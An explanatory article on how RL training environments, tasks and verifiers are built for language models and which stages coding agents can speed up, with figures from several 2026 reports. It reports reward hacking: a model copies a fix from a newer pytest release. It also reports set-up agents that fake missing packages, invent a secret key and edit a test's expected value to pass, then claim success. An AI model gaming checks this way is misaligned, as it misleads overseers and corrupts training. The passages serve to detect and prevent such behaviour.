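# Which parts of building reinforcement learning environments and verifiers AI coding agents can speed up

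## What an RL environment is and what work goes into building one

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it to teach their models tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. The model practises inside an RL environment, which is software that provides files, tools and simulated applications and sets the rules for what each action does. A program or a second model then scores the attempt.

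People build these environments, and coding agents increasingly do too. Coding agents are language models that read, write and run code over many steps with little supervision. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it kept a standard training recipe for that model, focused on producing tasks and environments, and attributes essentially all of the observed gains to that work. This is the company's assessment of its own model, but if it is even roughly right, how fast people can build good environments limits how fast models improve.

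### How a scored task trains a model

A builder can turn a fixed bug in a public Python library into a task. For example, a user described the bug in an issue, a written report on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a maintainer fixed it with a pull request, a proposed change that included both the new code and new tests. The builder restores the repository (the project's code and its full history) to the commit, or saved version, just before the fix. The model receives the repository in that state, with the text of the issue as its prompt, but does not see the tests.

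Those tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, to catch fixes that break something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes after the model's change and 0 otherwise. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes public collections with thousands of tasks of this form.

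Training begins when the model attempts the same task several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout: the model reads files, runs commands, edits code and hands in a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier, here the hidden tests, scores each one. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the scores within the group. In its simplest form each rollout has an advantage

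A_i = R_i − R̄,

where R_i is its own reward and R̄ is the group's mean. Say that 4 of 16 rollouts repair the bug. The mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. The weight update, a small change to the numbers that make up the model, makes the choices in the four successful rollouts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely.

If all 16 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and the weights don't change. The weights also don't change if all 16 fail. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general result that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and the size of the update grows with the standard deviation of the rewards. Builders therefore want tasks that the current model sometimes solves.

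A task costs money to run even when every rollout gets the same score and the model learns nothing from it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports figures for a model family from the electronics company Xiaomi. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, and a typical rollout ran to more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of training the larger model. Xiaomi filters out groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, but only after generating them. On some tasks with high pass rates, it partly avoids this waste by having a judge model grade the quality of each passing patch and the way the model worked, then multiplying the test result by those grades to get the reward. Sixteen passing rollouts can then earn different rewards, so the model can still learn from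 the group.

### Environment, task and verifier

In the repository example, the environment consists of the buggy code, the operating system, the installed libraries and the command line the model uses. Builders usually pack all this into a container, an isolated bundle of software that starts from the same state every time. The task consists of the prompt, the starting state and the verifier. In *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for deriving coding tasks from existing source code, the verifier stays outside the container until the model's work is graded.

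The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines an environment as a set of states, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function. In a code repository, a state is the content of all files and running programs, an action is an edit or a command, and the operating system determines the next state.

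Practitioners use these terms more loosely. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who published an interview study with the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, count scoring as part of the task, whereas the survey counts it as part of the environment. They also note that one copy of a spreadsheet program can be used for hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, because setting up a repository takes relatively little work. Another of their examples is an imitation of the rental site Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates and the verifier checks the answer.

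When no program can check the result, builders use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model or a person applies. The standard example is a "good" slide deck, for which vendors may hire consultants and designers to write the criteria, according to *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, ChinaTalk's article on the sale of environments to Chinese laboratories. In *The Training Grounds* (2026), the practitioner Hanchung Lee advises builders to use judge models only as a last resort, because programmatic checks are faster, cheaper and more consistent.

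Barber and Denain are the main source on how practitioners see this work. They gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, leading AI laboratories and newer model developers such as Cursor, nine on calls and nine in writing. The respondents are anonymous, some of them sell environments, and the study appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI presents as a home for more opinionated or informal pieces. The study is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure working times or error rates, so it is weak evidence of how difficult the work is.

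### How a score can be wrong

A false rejection occurs when the verifier fails an attempt that did the task. Zhang and colleagues found one in a task built from DVC, a tool for tracking versions of data. The hidden test relies on a private method and a private flag that the issue doesn't mention, so a model can fix the bug without them and still score 0. In another task, built from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the test also requires a second interface that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 rollouts during training, 30 did what the issue asked and received no reward, while the only one rewarded did more than the issue asked.

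A false acceptance is the opposite error, in which the verifier rewards an attempt that did not do the task. One patch for the data library pandas passed every original test but ignored an existing option called `into`. A short script exposed the bug, because the original code and the reference solution (a repair known to be correct) gave the same output and the model's patch gave a different one.

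Both errors are common in SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 such tasks. Zhang and colleagues had two language models from different companies examine every fail-to-pass check. For each suspect check, a coding agent wrote an alternative repair that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, the tests rejected at least one reasonable repair. On the tasks that survived the audit, 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. The 55% figure depends on a model's opinion of what counts as reasonable. Both models upheld the verdict for 48% of the tasks, and two of the human researchers, who had not seen the verdicts, both agreed on 33 of 45 suspect checks. The true share may be somewhat lower than 55%, though still substantial.

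Such errors reach the model through the comparison within a group. Tests that reject every reasonable repair give all rollouts a score of 0 and waste only computing time, but tests that reject only some of them push the update in a wrong direction. One pandas issue asks for a warning when users pass a certain kind of input but doesn't give its wording, and the hidden test requires the maintainers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed and four others failed only because of the wording, so the update favoured the maintainers' phrasing over the repair itself.

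Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting the verifier or the environment without doing the intended task. Xiaomi caught its model doing this on a bug in the testing tool pytest. The model installed a newer release of pytest, read the repaired source code and copied the fix. The copied patch may well be correct, and the tests can't detect where it came from, but training on it would still reward looking up answers. By contrast, the pandas patch that dropped an option was an ordinary mistake that the tests missed.

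### The life of one task

DeepSeek describes a coding pipeline that uses an agent at each stage. The first agent decides whether a project can run inside a container and whether a machine can verify the result. It picks a commit as the starting point, designs a sufficiently complex change and lists the behaviours that the tests should cover. A separate agent installs the dependencies, writes the test code and the task description, tries everything out, and removes traces that could give away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task. Another agent inspects the environment and their attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and ways to cheat. If it finds a fault, a repair agent corrects it and the task is inspected again. After delivery, DeepSeek continues to check the task using new rollouts from each later training run. The company adds that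 its model's ability to construct tasks remains "far from perfect".

One step in this sequence is a mechanical test that takes little effort. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, states it as R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1. The verifier must give 0 in the starting state E₀ and 1 in a reference state E* where the task is complete. For the repository, this means that the fail-to-pass tests fail before the reference solution is applied and all tests pass afterward. Xiaomi requires the same outcome in eight reruns to weed out tests whose results vary by chance. The test shows that the reward is attainable, but not whether the verifier scores other repairs correctly. The faulty SWE-Gym tasks had all passed a check of this kind.

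At Mechanize, a start-up that sells coding environments, an engineer is responsible for a task from the idea through the verifier to trial runs with the strongest available models, according to the company's advertisement for a *Software Engineering Intern*. Engineers write little code themselves and spend most of their time prompting coding agents. Quality assurance tends to take longer than any other phase. These descriptions come from the company's recruitment material, which includes no time records.

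### Five kinds of work

The stages mix kinds of labour that differ in one important respect: how cheaply a machine can tell whether the result is any good.

| Work | What goes in | What comes out | Cheap machine test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software set-up | A repository, or an application to imitate | A container that builds, runs and resets | Yes for a repository, less so for an imitation |
| Task and verifier writing | A bug report, a commit or an idea | Prompt, starting state, verifier, reference solution | In part: 0 at the start, 1 at the reference |
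| Expert judgement | A practitioner's knowledge | Rubrics, model answers, graded examples | No, only a test of consistency |
| Exploit hunting | A finished task and rollouts on it | Working exploits and a hardened verifier | Yes for an exploit, no for its absence |
| Human checking | The whole task with its scored rollouts | A decision to accept, repair or drop it | No |

A repository usually comes with a test suite, so a failed installation is obvious immediately. A copy of a commercial website has no such tests, and it can run smoothly while behaving differently from the original. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that quickly generated, buggy copies lead to many useless environments.

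Building an environment requires expert judgement when success depends on professional standards. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), finance professionals, doctors and lawyers work as contractors who design tasks, write expected solutions and specify what earns reward. A machine can test whether judge models apply such a rubric consistently, as Xiaomi does. Xiaomi acknowledges in its report that consistency alone does not show that a rubric captures the task, since several judges can agree on a bad criterion.

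It is hard to know when to stop searching for exploits. Anyone can confirm an exploit by running it and checking the score, but a search that finds nothing may have been too short. Xiaomi keeps auditing rollouts during training because the improving model may find shortcuts that the earlier search missed.

People review whatever the other tests leave unresolved, but they can make mistakes too. When two of Zhang's co-authors reviewed 15 patches that the audit had labelled as false acceptances, one agreed with the label in 10 cases and the other in 12.

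### Who builds environments

AI laboratories build many environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that the laboratories had recently moved substantially more of this work in house, which avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps training priorities secret. Start-ups supply the rest, along with older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which once sold mainly human-labelled data and can quickly staff a project with experts. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Barber and Denain think product companies such as Salesforce, which know the quirks of their own software best, probably help build tasks when they partner with laboratories. A single training run can draw on several sources. Xiaomi, for example, combined its own pipelines with public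 collections and licensed vendor data.

Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from backers including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Halluminate, a nine-person company that simulates financial work, says that four of the five large American laboratories with closed models are paying customers, according to Inc. Russia. Arcfront, a new company, makes nearly the same claim and says it has developed over 1,000 environments, but CIOL's *Scaler Cofounder Anshuman Singh Launches AI Startup Arcfront* (2026) notes that it has not named the laboratories. These figures are evidence of demand, but they don't show how long a sound task takes to make.

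Coding agents already do part of most of this work, but it is unclear which of the five kinds they speed up and what limits the pace after that. Human checking is the obvious candidate, given Mechanize's account of its working week and the interviewees who named quality control as the hard part of growing. However, sellers of environments have reasons to say so, and there are fewer measured results than opinions on the point. It is also easy to confuse building environments faster with running them faster. DeepSeek raised the number of containers one machine can run at once from roughly 1,000 to more than 2,500, which makes rollouts cheaper but doesn't change the time needed to write and check a task.

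## Setting up the software an environment runs on

Software set-up is the easiest part of the work to automate, because existing software usually provides an easy test of correctness. An agent can run a repository's test suite, or check that a faster simulator does the same thing as the old one after any given action. It can install something, run the test, read the error and try again without waiting for a person. Websites offer less to compare against, since the builder sees the pages but not the code behind them, and a world that an agent invents from a one-line theme has no original to compare with.

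### From a commit to a working container

Old code often fails to run on a new machine because libraries are missing or their versions conflict. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a study in which only 25% of files in the statistical language R ran at the first attempt. Developers find container configuration files time-consuming to write, and the work often requires knowledge of system administration (*Speculative Forking*, 2026).

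Microsoft's RepoLaunch system splits software setup between several agents. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in detail, and other pipelines follow a similar order.

The pipeline starts with a copy of the repository at the commit before the fix. This copy shouldn't contain later history, because a model could read the fix there. *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that removes later commits before any agent sees the code.

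In RepoLaunch, an agent scans the repository's file tree and reads the configuration and instruction files, which usually show the programming language and the libraries the project needs. The agent uses these files to choose a base image, a minimal operating system with the basic tools for that language. It then starts a container from this image and copies the repository into it.

Another agent installs the dependencies and compiles the code. It has a command line and a web search tool, so it can look up an unfamiliar error message and try something else. It gets 60 steps on Linux and 90 on Windows, and no single command may run longer than 30 minutes. The agent receives instructions on the common build and test tools for each language. Li and colleagues found that these instructions affect the success rate, because current models lack enough knowledge of the many tools in use. By contrast,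 a well-chosen base image only saves steps and disk space.

The agent then looks for the command that runs the project's tests. If most tests pass, a second agent checks that the output gives a result for each test and that the tests of core functions pass. The second agent then either saves the container as an image, from which anyone can start an identical copy, or returns the job for another attempt. Li and colleagues inspected 100 builds that the second agent had approved and found two incomplete, both of which a later stage caught.

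A model in training will edit the code, and many languages need to compile the edited code before the tests can run. A further agent therefore reduces the long command history to a minimal list that installs changed dependencies and recompiles the project, then runs the list to confirm that it works. The same agent writes a parser, a short Python function that reads the test output and records the result of each test. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the parser is a function

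Π: L → O^T,

where L is the set of possible test logs, T is the set of tests and O = {pass, fail, skip}. Test tools print their results in different formats, so a parser for one project may not work for another.

Finally, the pipeline runs the tests before and after applying the maintainers' fix to sort them into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If none are fail-to-pass, it drops the pull request.

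In MindForge, the agent writes a script whose exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, shows whether the bug is fixed. Zero means it is. Exit codes work the same way in every language, so MindForge doesn't need parsers. The agent also has to write a Dockerfile, a text recipe for building the container from a clean base image. A Dockerfile is easier to inspect or run on another machine than a saved container that an agent has been changing for an hour. A control program then uses the Dockerfile to build a fresh container that the agent can't touch. It runs the script there on the buggy code, where it must fail, and on the repaired code, where it must succeed. If either check goes wrong, the agent receives the error and tries again.

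### How often set-up succeeds

Published success rates vary widely, mainly because the pipelines count different things as success. Li and colleagues report a 78% build rate for RepoLaunch. In their data for five language groups (JavaScript and TypeScript, C and C++, C#, Java, and Go), 2,735 GitHub issues remained after a language model filtered out those with unreliable descriptions. RepoLaunch built the project for 2,276 of them and produced working rebuild commands and parsers for 2,076. Only 906 had a test that failed before the fix and passed after it.

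The table lists these counts with MindForge's results and those of two other studies. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) compared its system, Graph2Env, with general coding agents on 200 repositories. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested a system on 54 scientific repositories.

| Source | Starting material | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,735 issues, five language groups | The project builds and most tests pass | 83% |
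| Li and colleagues | The same issues | A test also changes from fail to pass | 33% |
| Chen and colleagues | About 3,900 pull requests, four languages | The recipe builds, and a new script fails before the fix and passes after it | 49% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same pull requests | The tests also separate cleanly from the fix | About 44% |
| *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* | 200 repositories | The recipe builds | 90% |
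| *EnvAgent* | 54 scientific repositories | The container builds and runs | 67–91%, depending on the model |

RepoLaunch loses more issues at the last step than at any other. Many of these losses may have little to do with installation, since a pull request that adds no suitable test fails the check even if the container works. The MindForge sample consists of Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust projects, and Chen and colleagues attribute its failures to the kind of task. After a preliminary manual analysis, they conclude that the failed 51% were requests for new features. A script for a bug can often just call the affected code and check that it no longer crashes, while a script for a new feature has to test whether the feature works. They then say, more cautiously, that this difference probably explains a non-trivial part of the failures. If they are right, much of the difficulty was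 in writing the verifier.

MindForge couldn't separate the tests from the repair in about 10% of the containers it built. Rust programmers, for example, often put tests in the same file as the code they test. After those losses, about 1,700 usable tasks remained.

General coding agents now do nearly as well as specialised systems on the simplest measure, whether the recipe builds. On the 200 repositories, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 171 recipes that built, against 180 for Graph2Env. SWE-agent, an older coding agent, produced 111, as did a rule-based tool that infers Python libraries from the source code. Graph2Env's containers were on average more than three times as large as Claude Code's, partly because it often installed compilers and rarely deleted temporary files.

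In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University report using RepoLaunch on a larger scale, building more than 10,000 verifiable environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages to train their model. For a separate set of synthetic command-line tasks, agents write the task and the container together, and more than 90% of the containers build successfully. This is probably easier than setting up an existing repository, since the agent can choose software it knows how to install.

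These pipelines almost certainly save engineers a lot of time, but none of these sources measured how much. Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence by comparing RepoLaunch, which produced 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories, with an earlier multilingual benchmark that had 300 tasks from 41. They see the older benchmark's small size as a sign of how hard manual set-up is. But five of them refined RepoLaunch over a year, and the experiments occupied six machines for 30 days. Chen and colleagues give no cost per container, but they describe a way to reduce it. MindForge works through a project's commits from newest to oldest, gives the agent the last successful recipe as a starting point, and abandons the project after several failures in a row.

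### Containers that pass for the wrong reason

A container can pass a check without working. SetupX is a set-up system that tests its containers more strictly than most. According to a summary by Matter, a student at Uppsala University, about 90% of repositories passed a static check, which looks for missing libraries without running anything, but only 38% passed when SetupX loaded the libraries inside the container. DeployBench, a benchmark that requires agents to run an experiment from a research paper, recorded 181 failures. In 102 of them, the agent had stopped too early, after checks that didn't fully cover the task.

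Matter's experiments show how this can happen. He built four small repositories, each of which needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, such as one on a private server that required a password. The agent should have reported that set-up was impossible, so any passing test meant that it had cheated. Two existing systems, SetupX and Repo2Run, usually wrote a fake package just good enough to pass the tests, and both mostly reported success. In a larger project, SetupX made up a missing secret key and changed the expected value in a test to match it.

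Comparing test results before and after the fix may not reveal a fake package. If the package satisfies the tests, they can still fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code, as they should. The task then looks sound, but the model practises on software that behaves differently from the real package.

A rule in SetupX's prompt against faking the package only reduced the faking, from all 16 runs to 15 of 24. Matter then built a simpler agent, gave it the rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, and saw no cheating in 16 runs with two different models. The same fix took more work in the two existing systems. Both needed a dedicated tool for reporting the problem, and Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less weight on passing tests. These are small experiments on artificial repositories, so they don't show how often agents fake packages in ordinary projects. SetupX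 found the missing component in all three cases Matter tried where it was available from a public source.

### Translating slow simulators into fast ones

Agents can also rewrite a working environment to run faster, which is useful when the simulator takes up much of the training time. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview produce fast versions of five environments. Most of these run on JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once on a graphics processor, and one is in Rust, a fast compiled language.

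The new version has to behave like the original. For the same random seed and the same sequence of actions, both should return identical observations, rewards and end points at every step. For the one physics simulation, HalfCheetah, a small difference of up to 0.001 per step is acceptable. Nobody can check every possible sequence of actions, so the verification has four levels:

1. The agent translates one component at a time and tests it separately.
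2. Tests check that the components work together.
3. Both versions run 100 complete episodes with the same seeds and actions, and a program compares them step by step.
4. The researchers train a policy, the network that chooses actions, in one version and run it in the other, then repeat this in the opposite direction. The scores should agree within a margin set in advance.

If the code fails at any level, the agent goes back and repairs it, because a tiny error in the rules can accumulate over thousands of steps and cause the policy to learn the wrong things.

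The lower levels of tests locate errors that the third level, which compares whole episodes, can only detect. Karten and colleagues repeated the HalfCheetah translation using only whole-episode comparisons. The agent failed in 42 attempts over 35 minutes because the comparisons showed that the cheetah moved wrongly but not that a force had the wrong sign. With the full set of tests, the agent succeeded after five attempts, which cost $0.82. In the largest translation, of a Pokémon battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code, component tests caught 68% of the bugs and whole-episode comparisons caught only 8%.

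| Environment | Agent cost | Compared with | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | $0.05 | An optimised version in the language C | 42× in training |
| Game Boy emulator | $0.43 | An existing emulator on the same processor cores | 1.5× in training |
| HalfCheetah | $3.26 | MJX, Google's version for graphics processors | 1.04× in simulation |
| Pokémon card game | $4.98 | A version in Python | 6.6× in training |
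| Pokémon battles | About $6 | A web server designed for human players | About 22,000× in training |

The cost, which stayed below $10 in every case, covers the agent's model usage, not engineers' time. Karten and colleagues extrapolated the $6 figure from five of about 30 modules. They say such rewrites traditionally took months of specialised work, but they didn't measure this or time their own work on the prompts and tests. The closest figure they cite for labour comes from Google, where language models helped reduce the effort of moving code between systems by about 50%.

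The speed gain depends on how slow the original was. The Pokémon server was never meant for training, and much of the 22,000-fold gain comes from running 65,000 battles at once on a graphics processor. The new HalfCheetah simulator, which the agent produced for a few dollars, was barely faster than Google's optimised engine. Faster simulation probably also helps less when training a large language model, which takes much longer to generate each action than a small game-playing network does.

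Karten and colleagues report that all five translations passed every level, but one result looks doubtful. They allowed a difference of 100 points when a HalfCheetah policy moved between versions. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in Google's version, a difference of 107, which shouldn't pass. Scores also varied so much between training runs that the test could hardly have detected a small error. The researchers acknowledge that a better policy might reach situations theirs never did and reveal further differences.

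The card game comes closest to the cases where no original is available. The team built a Python version from rules on official websites and used it as the reference. An early attempt used the rules of a different card game, and tests caught the mistake. Later comparisons show that the fast version matches the Python version, but they can't show that the Python version matches the real game.

### Copies of websites

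Practitioners disagree most about agent-built copies of websites. The lab researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy copies saw good reasons to use copies but said that everyone "vibe codes" them, accepting an agent's code without much inspection. High-quality copies are expensive. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a copy of a complex product such as Slack.

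In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) report far lower costs. They gave a coding agent screenshots of 149 real websites and had it write the pages, server code and database for each one. The agent then clicked through each copy in a browser and repaired the faults it found. Building a website and generating about 50 tasks for it took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The agent also wrote a programming interface to the database, so a short program can check whether a web agent completed its task.

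Four graduate students with computer science backgrounds checked a small sample, with two rating each item. Navigation and forms always worked, logging in worked 95% of the time and search 81%. The students could carry out 90% of the tasks as described. The programs that check the results were correct only 76% of the time. The most common cause of errors was a set-up fault in which resetting a website filled its database with different random data, so the stored answers no longer matched. Rerunning the checking programs detects such errors.

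These results contradict the strongest form of the researcher's complaint. Chae and colleagues also trained two small language models on successful attempts at the generated tasks, and both improved on a benchmark of unfamiliar websites. One solved 13.9% of the benchmark's tasks, up from 7.9%. That score is still low, but the gain suggests that the model learned something useful from the copies.

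However, the students checked whether the functions worked, which is easier than checking whether they behaved like the original. Screenshots don't show how a shop handles two customers who want the last item, and the agent had to make up whatever it couldn't see. The $3.60 covers only computing costs, so it isn't comparable to the prices above, since a vendor's price also includes salaries, profit and probably a much more faithful copy. The cheap copies may be good enough for teaching general browsing skills, while the researcher's scepticism may be justified if the aim is to teach the details of one product.

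### Worlds with no original

Sometimes an agent gets only a description. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 500 websites in six areas, including banking, healthcare and online shopping. Each had 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. The researchers counted a task as feasible if at least one limited sequence of actions could complete it.

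Only 48.6% of tasks were feasible on the raw websites. Each website had 12.4 defects on average, 4.9 of which prevented a task from being completed. Some links went nowhere, some fields contained invalid values, and some pages contradicted each other about the same product or person. Missing buttons or steps were less common but the most likely to make a task impossible. A person checking pages one at a time could easily miss these defects, since each page can look fine on its own.

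In the repair process, ordinary programs check links and database fields, while language models look for contradictions and impossible tasks. The system repairs serious defects first, especially those that cause others, then checks again. Three rounds raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%, and the complete method reached 94.8% in 18 minutes per website. Human testers' success rate rose from 36.9% to 91.4%.

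Repairing only the faults in links and database fields, which were the easiest to test, raised the share of feasible tasks to just 53.2%, and human testers did worse than on the raw websites. With one pass by a single GPT-4 reviewer, the share reached 70.4%. GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one might do better. Removing the check for impossible tasks lowered the share of feasible tasks from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the success rate of an agent trained on the websites from 58.7% to 38.5%.

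This procedure does not compare the websites to real ones. A generated bank website can be consistent and usable but still follow rules that no real bank would use. This may be harmless if the aim is to teach a model to fill in forms, but it is a problem if the model is supposed to learn banking.

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also generates the rules of its worlds, including some in which poison restores health. It started with 100 themes for small game-like worlds. A language model expanded each theme into a detailed description, and coding agents turned the description into a program of several hundred lines and repaired it until it ran. The average cost was $4.12. An automatic agent could play 90 of the worlds without a crash, but only 65 passed all the checks.

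Most of the discarded worlds failed a test used in place of comparison with an original. Two language models of different ability played each world, and the researchers discarded it if the weaker one consistently scored higher, since a world that rewards skill should favour the stronger player. This test can catch rewards that are close to random, but it can't show that the program follows its own description, because the stronger model might also win under wrongly implemented rules.

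Of the 25 themes that people reviewed and changed at the start, 80% led to a world that passed all checks, compared with 60% of the 75 themes that came entirely from a language model. The reviewers mainly prevented contradictory rules, which had resulted from vague or repetitive descriptions. Worlds from the reviewed themes were also cheaper to generate, at $3.48 instead of $4.33, not counting the reviewers' time.

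## Writing tasks of the right difficulty

A working environment still needs tasks. Coding agents now do much of the work of producing tasks of an existing kind, for example by removing a feature from each of several thousand programs and asking the model to put it back. They do only part of the work of inventing new kinds of task, which means finding something that models do badly and turning it into an assignment that a verifier can score. Builders disagree about how much this limitation matters.

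### What makes a task useful

A task has to be feasible. If every rollout fails, the task may be too hard for the model, or it may be impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a 0% pass rate is a bad sign unless another person has attempted the task blind and succeeded.

A task also has to be hard for the current model, but not too hard, because a group of rollouts with identical scores gives no training signal. With a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and it is largest at p = 0.5. Jiaxin Zhang's review *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) therefore recommends selecting tasks by how much the current model can learn from them rather than by difficulty.

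The size of the group of rollouts determines how hard a task can usefully be. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the probability that all G rollouts in a group get the same score as

q^G + (1 − q)^G,

where q is the chance that one rollout passes. With groups of 8, a task with a 10% pass rate teaches nothing 43% of the time, and one with a 5% pass rate 66% of the time. By the same formula, a task with a 2% pass rate is wasted on 72% of groups of 16 but only 27% of groups of 64.

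This fits the rules of thumb that practitioners gave Barber and Denain. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The same person wanted a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model can start to learn from the hardest ones after some training on the others. The interviewees based these figures on experience and offered no experiments to support them.

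A low pass rate can also come from a fault in the task. The AI developer Reflection lists several in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026): missing context, websites the model can't reach, and limits on time or memory that are too strict. A task can look too easy because the question gives away the answer.

Mechanize expects its engineers to use many rollouts to explain why the strongest models fail each task. A failure is good if the model ignored the conventions of the codebase, for example by writing English text directly into a page of an application that supports several languages, and bad if the prompt was unclear. One unclear prompt asked the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, but the verifier checked only the original and gave a score of 0.

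Tasks should also differ from each other. Reflection compares the text of every new task with the ones it already has. It splits each text into overlapping sequences of seven characters and calculates

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of distinct sequences that two texts have in common. It removes a task if the value reaches 0.95, or 0.80 if the other text belongs to a benchmark. This method misses paraphrases and translations, so Reflection also labels its command-line tasks with up to 460 tags for subject, properties and style of instruction. Completely unrelated tasks aren't ideal either, according to a researcher who told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills.

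### Measuring difficulty with rollouts

A program can measure a task's difficulty by running the model on it several times and counting the successes. This takes computing time but almost no human work, so measuring difficulty is the easiest part of task writing to automate.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) started with 36,884 candidate coding tasks. It removed some with simple checks, had an open model attempt each of the others four times, and kept the 2,699 (about 7%) that the model solved one, two or three times. *ProgAgent* (2026) kept tasks with a pass rate above 0 and below 80% at every size of the task, which left 215 of 250 candidates. This share is probably much higher because the candidates had already been checked and repaired, including an audit in which a second agent wrote its own solution to each one.

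Four attempts are too few to identify the hardest useful tasks. A task with a 5% pass rate has an 81% chance of failing all four, so the LEGO-RL filter removes most tasks this hard, which Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

It is less clear how much the exact range matters. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained a model on open-ended questions, with a judge model scoring the answers against rubrics, and compared three ranges of pass rates. The 20–50% range did best on two of three tests, including creative writing, where it scored 39.5 points against 37.1 for the 40–60% range and 35.1 for the 10–30% range. The 40–60% range was slightly ahead on the third test. The 10–30% range also had fewer than half as many examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of quantity.

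Pass rates rise as the model improves, and a fixed collection gradually becomes less useful. The system in *FrogNano* (2026) generates new coding tasks during training, tests them with rollouts from the current model, and keeps those in a target range for the next batch. Where a generator has an adjustable difficulty setting, builders can also estimate the right setting directly. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that assumes

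p = 1 / (1 + e^((d − μ)/s)),

where d is the setting, μ is the setting at which the model succeeds half the time, and s controls how gradually the pass rate falls. The method considers several candidate curves. After each group of rollouts, it gives more weight to the curves that best predicted the number of successes, and it then usually sets the next task near the estimated midpoint.

Partial credit can also help a model learn from hard tasks. Mehta and colleagues reward the share of requested checks that a rollout passes, but give 0 if it breaks any existing test. A rollout that passes 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25, so the model can learn from a group in which no rollout finishes the task. This can make a large difference, because their model's failed attempts on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing programs, typically passed 86% of the target tests.

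### Taking tasks out of existing code

*CodeMidas*, from researchers at Xiaomi and several universities, uses agents to produce coding tasks from source code alone. Many older methods need a bug report, a commit or an existing test for each task, and these are far scarcer than source code.

An agent first searches a project for a feature that users can call from outside and whose results a program can observe. This might be a command-line tool, a function that returns a value, or a set of functions that change something stored between calls. The agent traces the code the feature depends on, removes the feature's core, and adjusts the rest so that the project makes sense as a starting point. The original code becomes the reference solution.

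The agent also writes a behavioural specification, which describes the inputs, the visible behaviour and the public interfaces but leaves the internal design to the model. To create tests, an agent chooses inputs for each requirement in the specification, runs the original code on them and records the results. It should test only what the specification requires. For example, a test can require a certain type of error but not a particular wording of the error message. The agent then reviews its tests for requirements that the specification doesn't justify.

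Next, an agent installs the project and deletes compiled files and other leftovers that could reveal the missing code. The pipeline then repeats the usual before-and-after check in six fresh containers, two with the feature missing and four with the original code restored.

The surviving tasks then go through three filters that use rollouts:

1. An agent deliberately searches the environment for leaked solutions. If a second review confirms that a leak allows the model to skip the work, the pipeline rejects the task.
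2. An agent attempts the task four times, and another agent compares its own judgement of each attempt with the test result. The pipeline rejects tasks where the tests turn out to be faulty.
3. A strong model makes several attempts, and the pipeline keeps the task only if some succeed and some fail.

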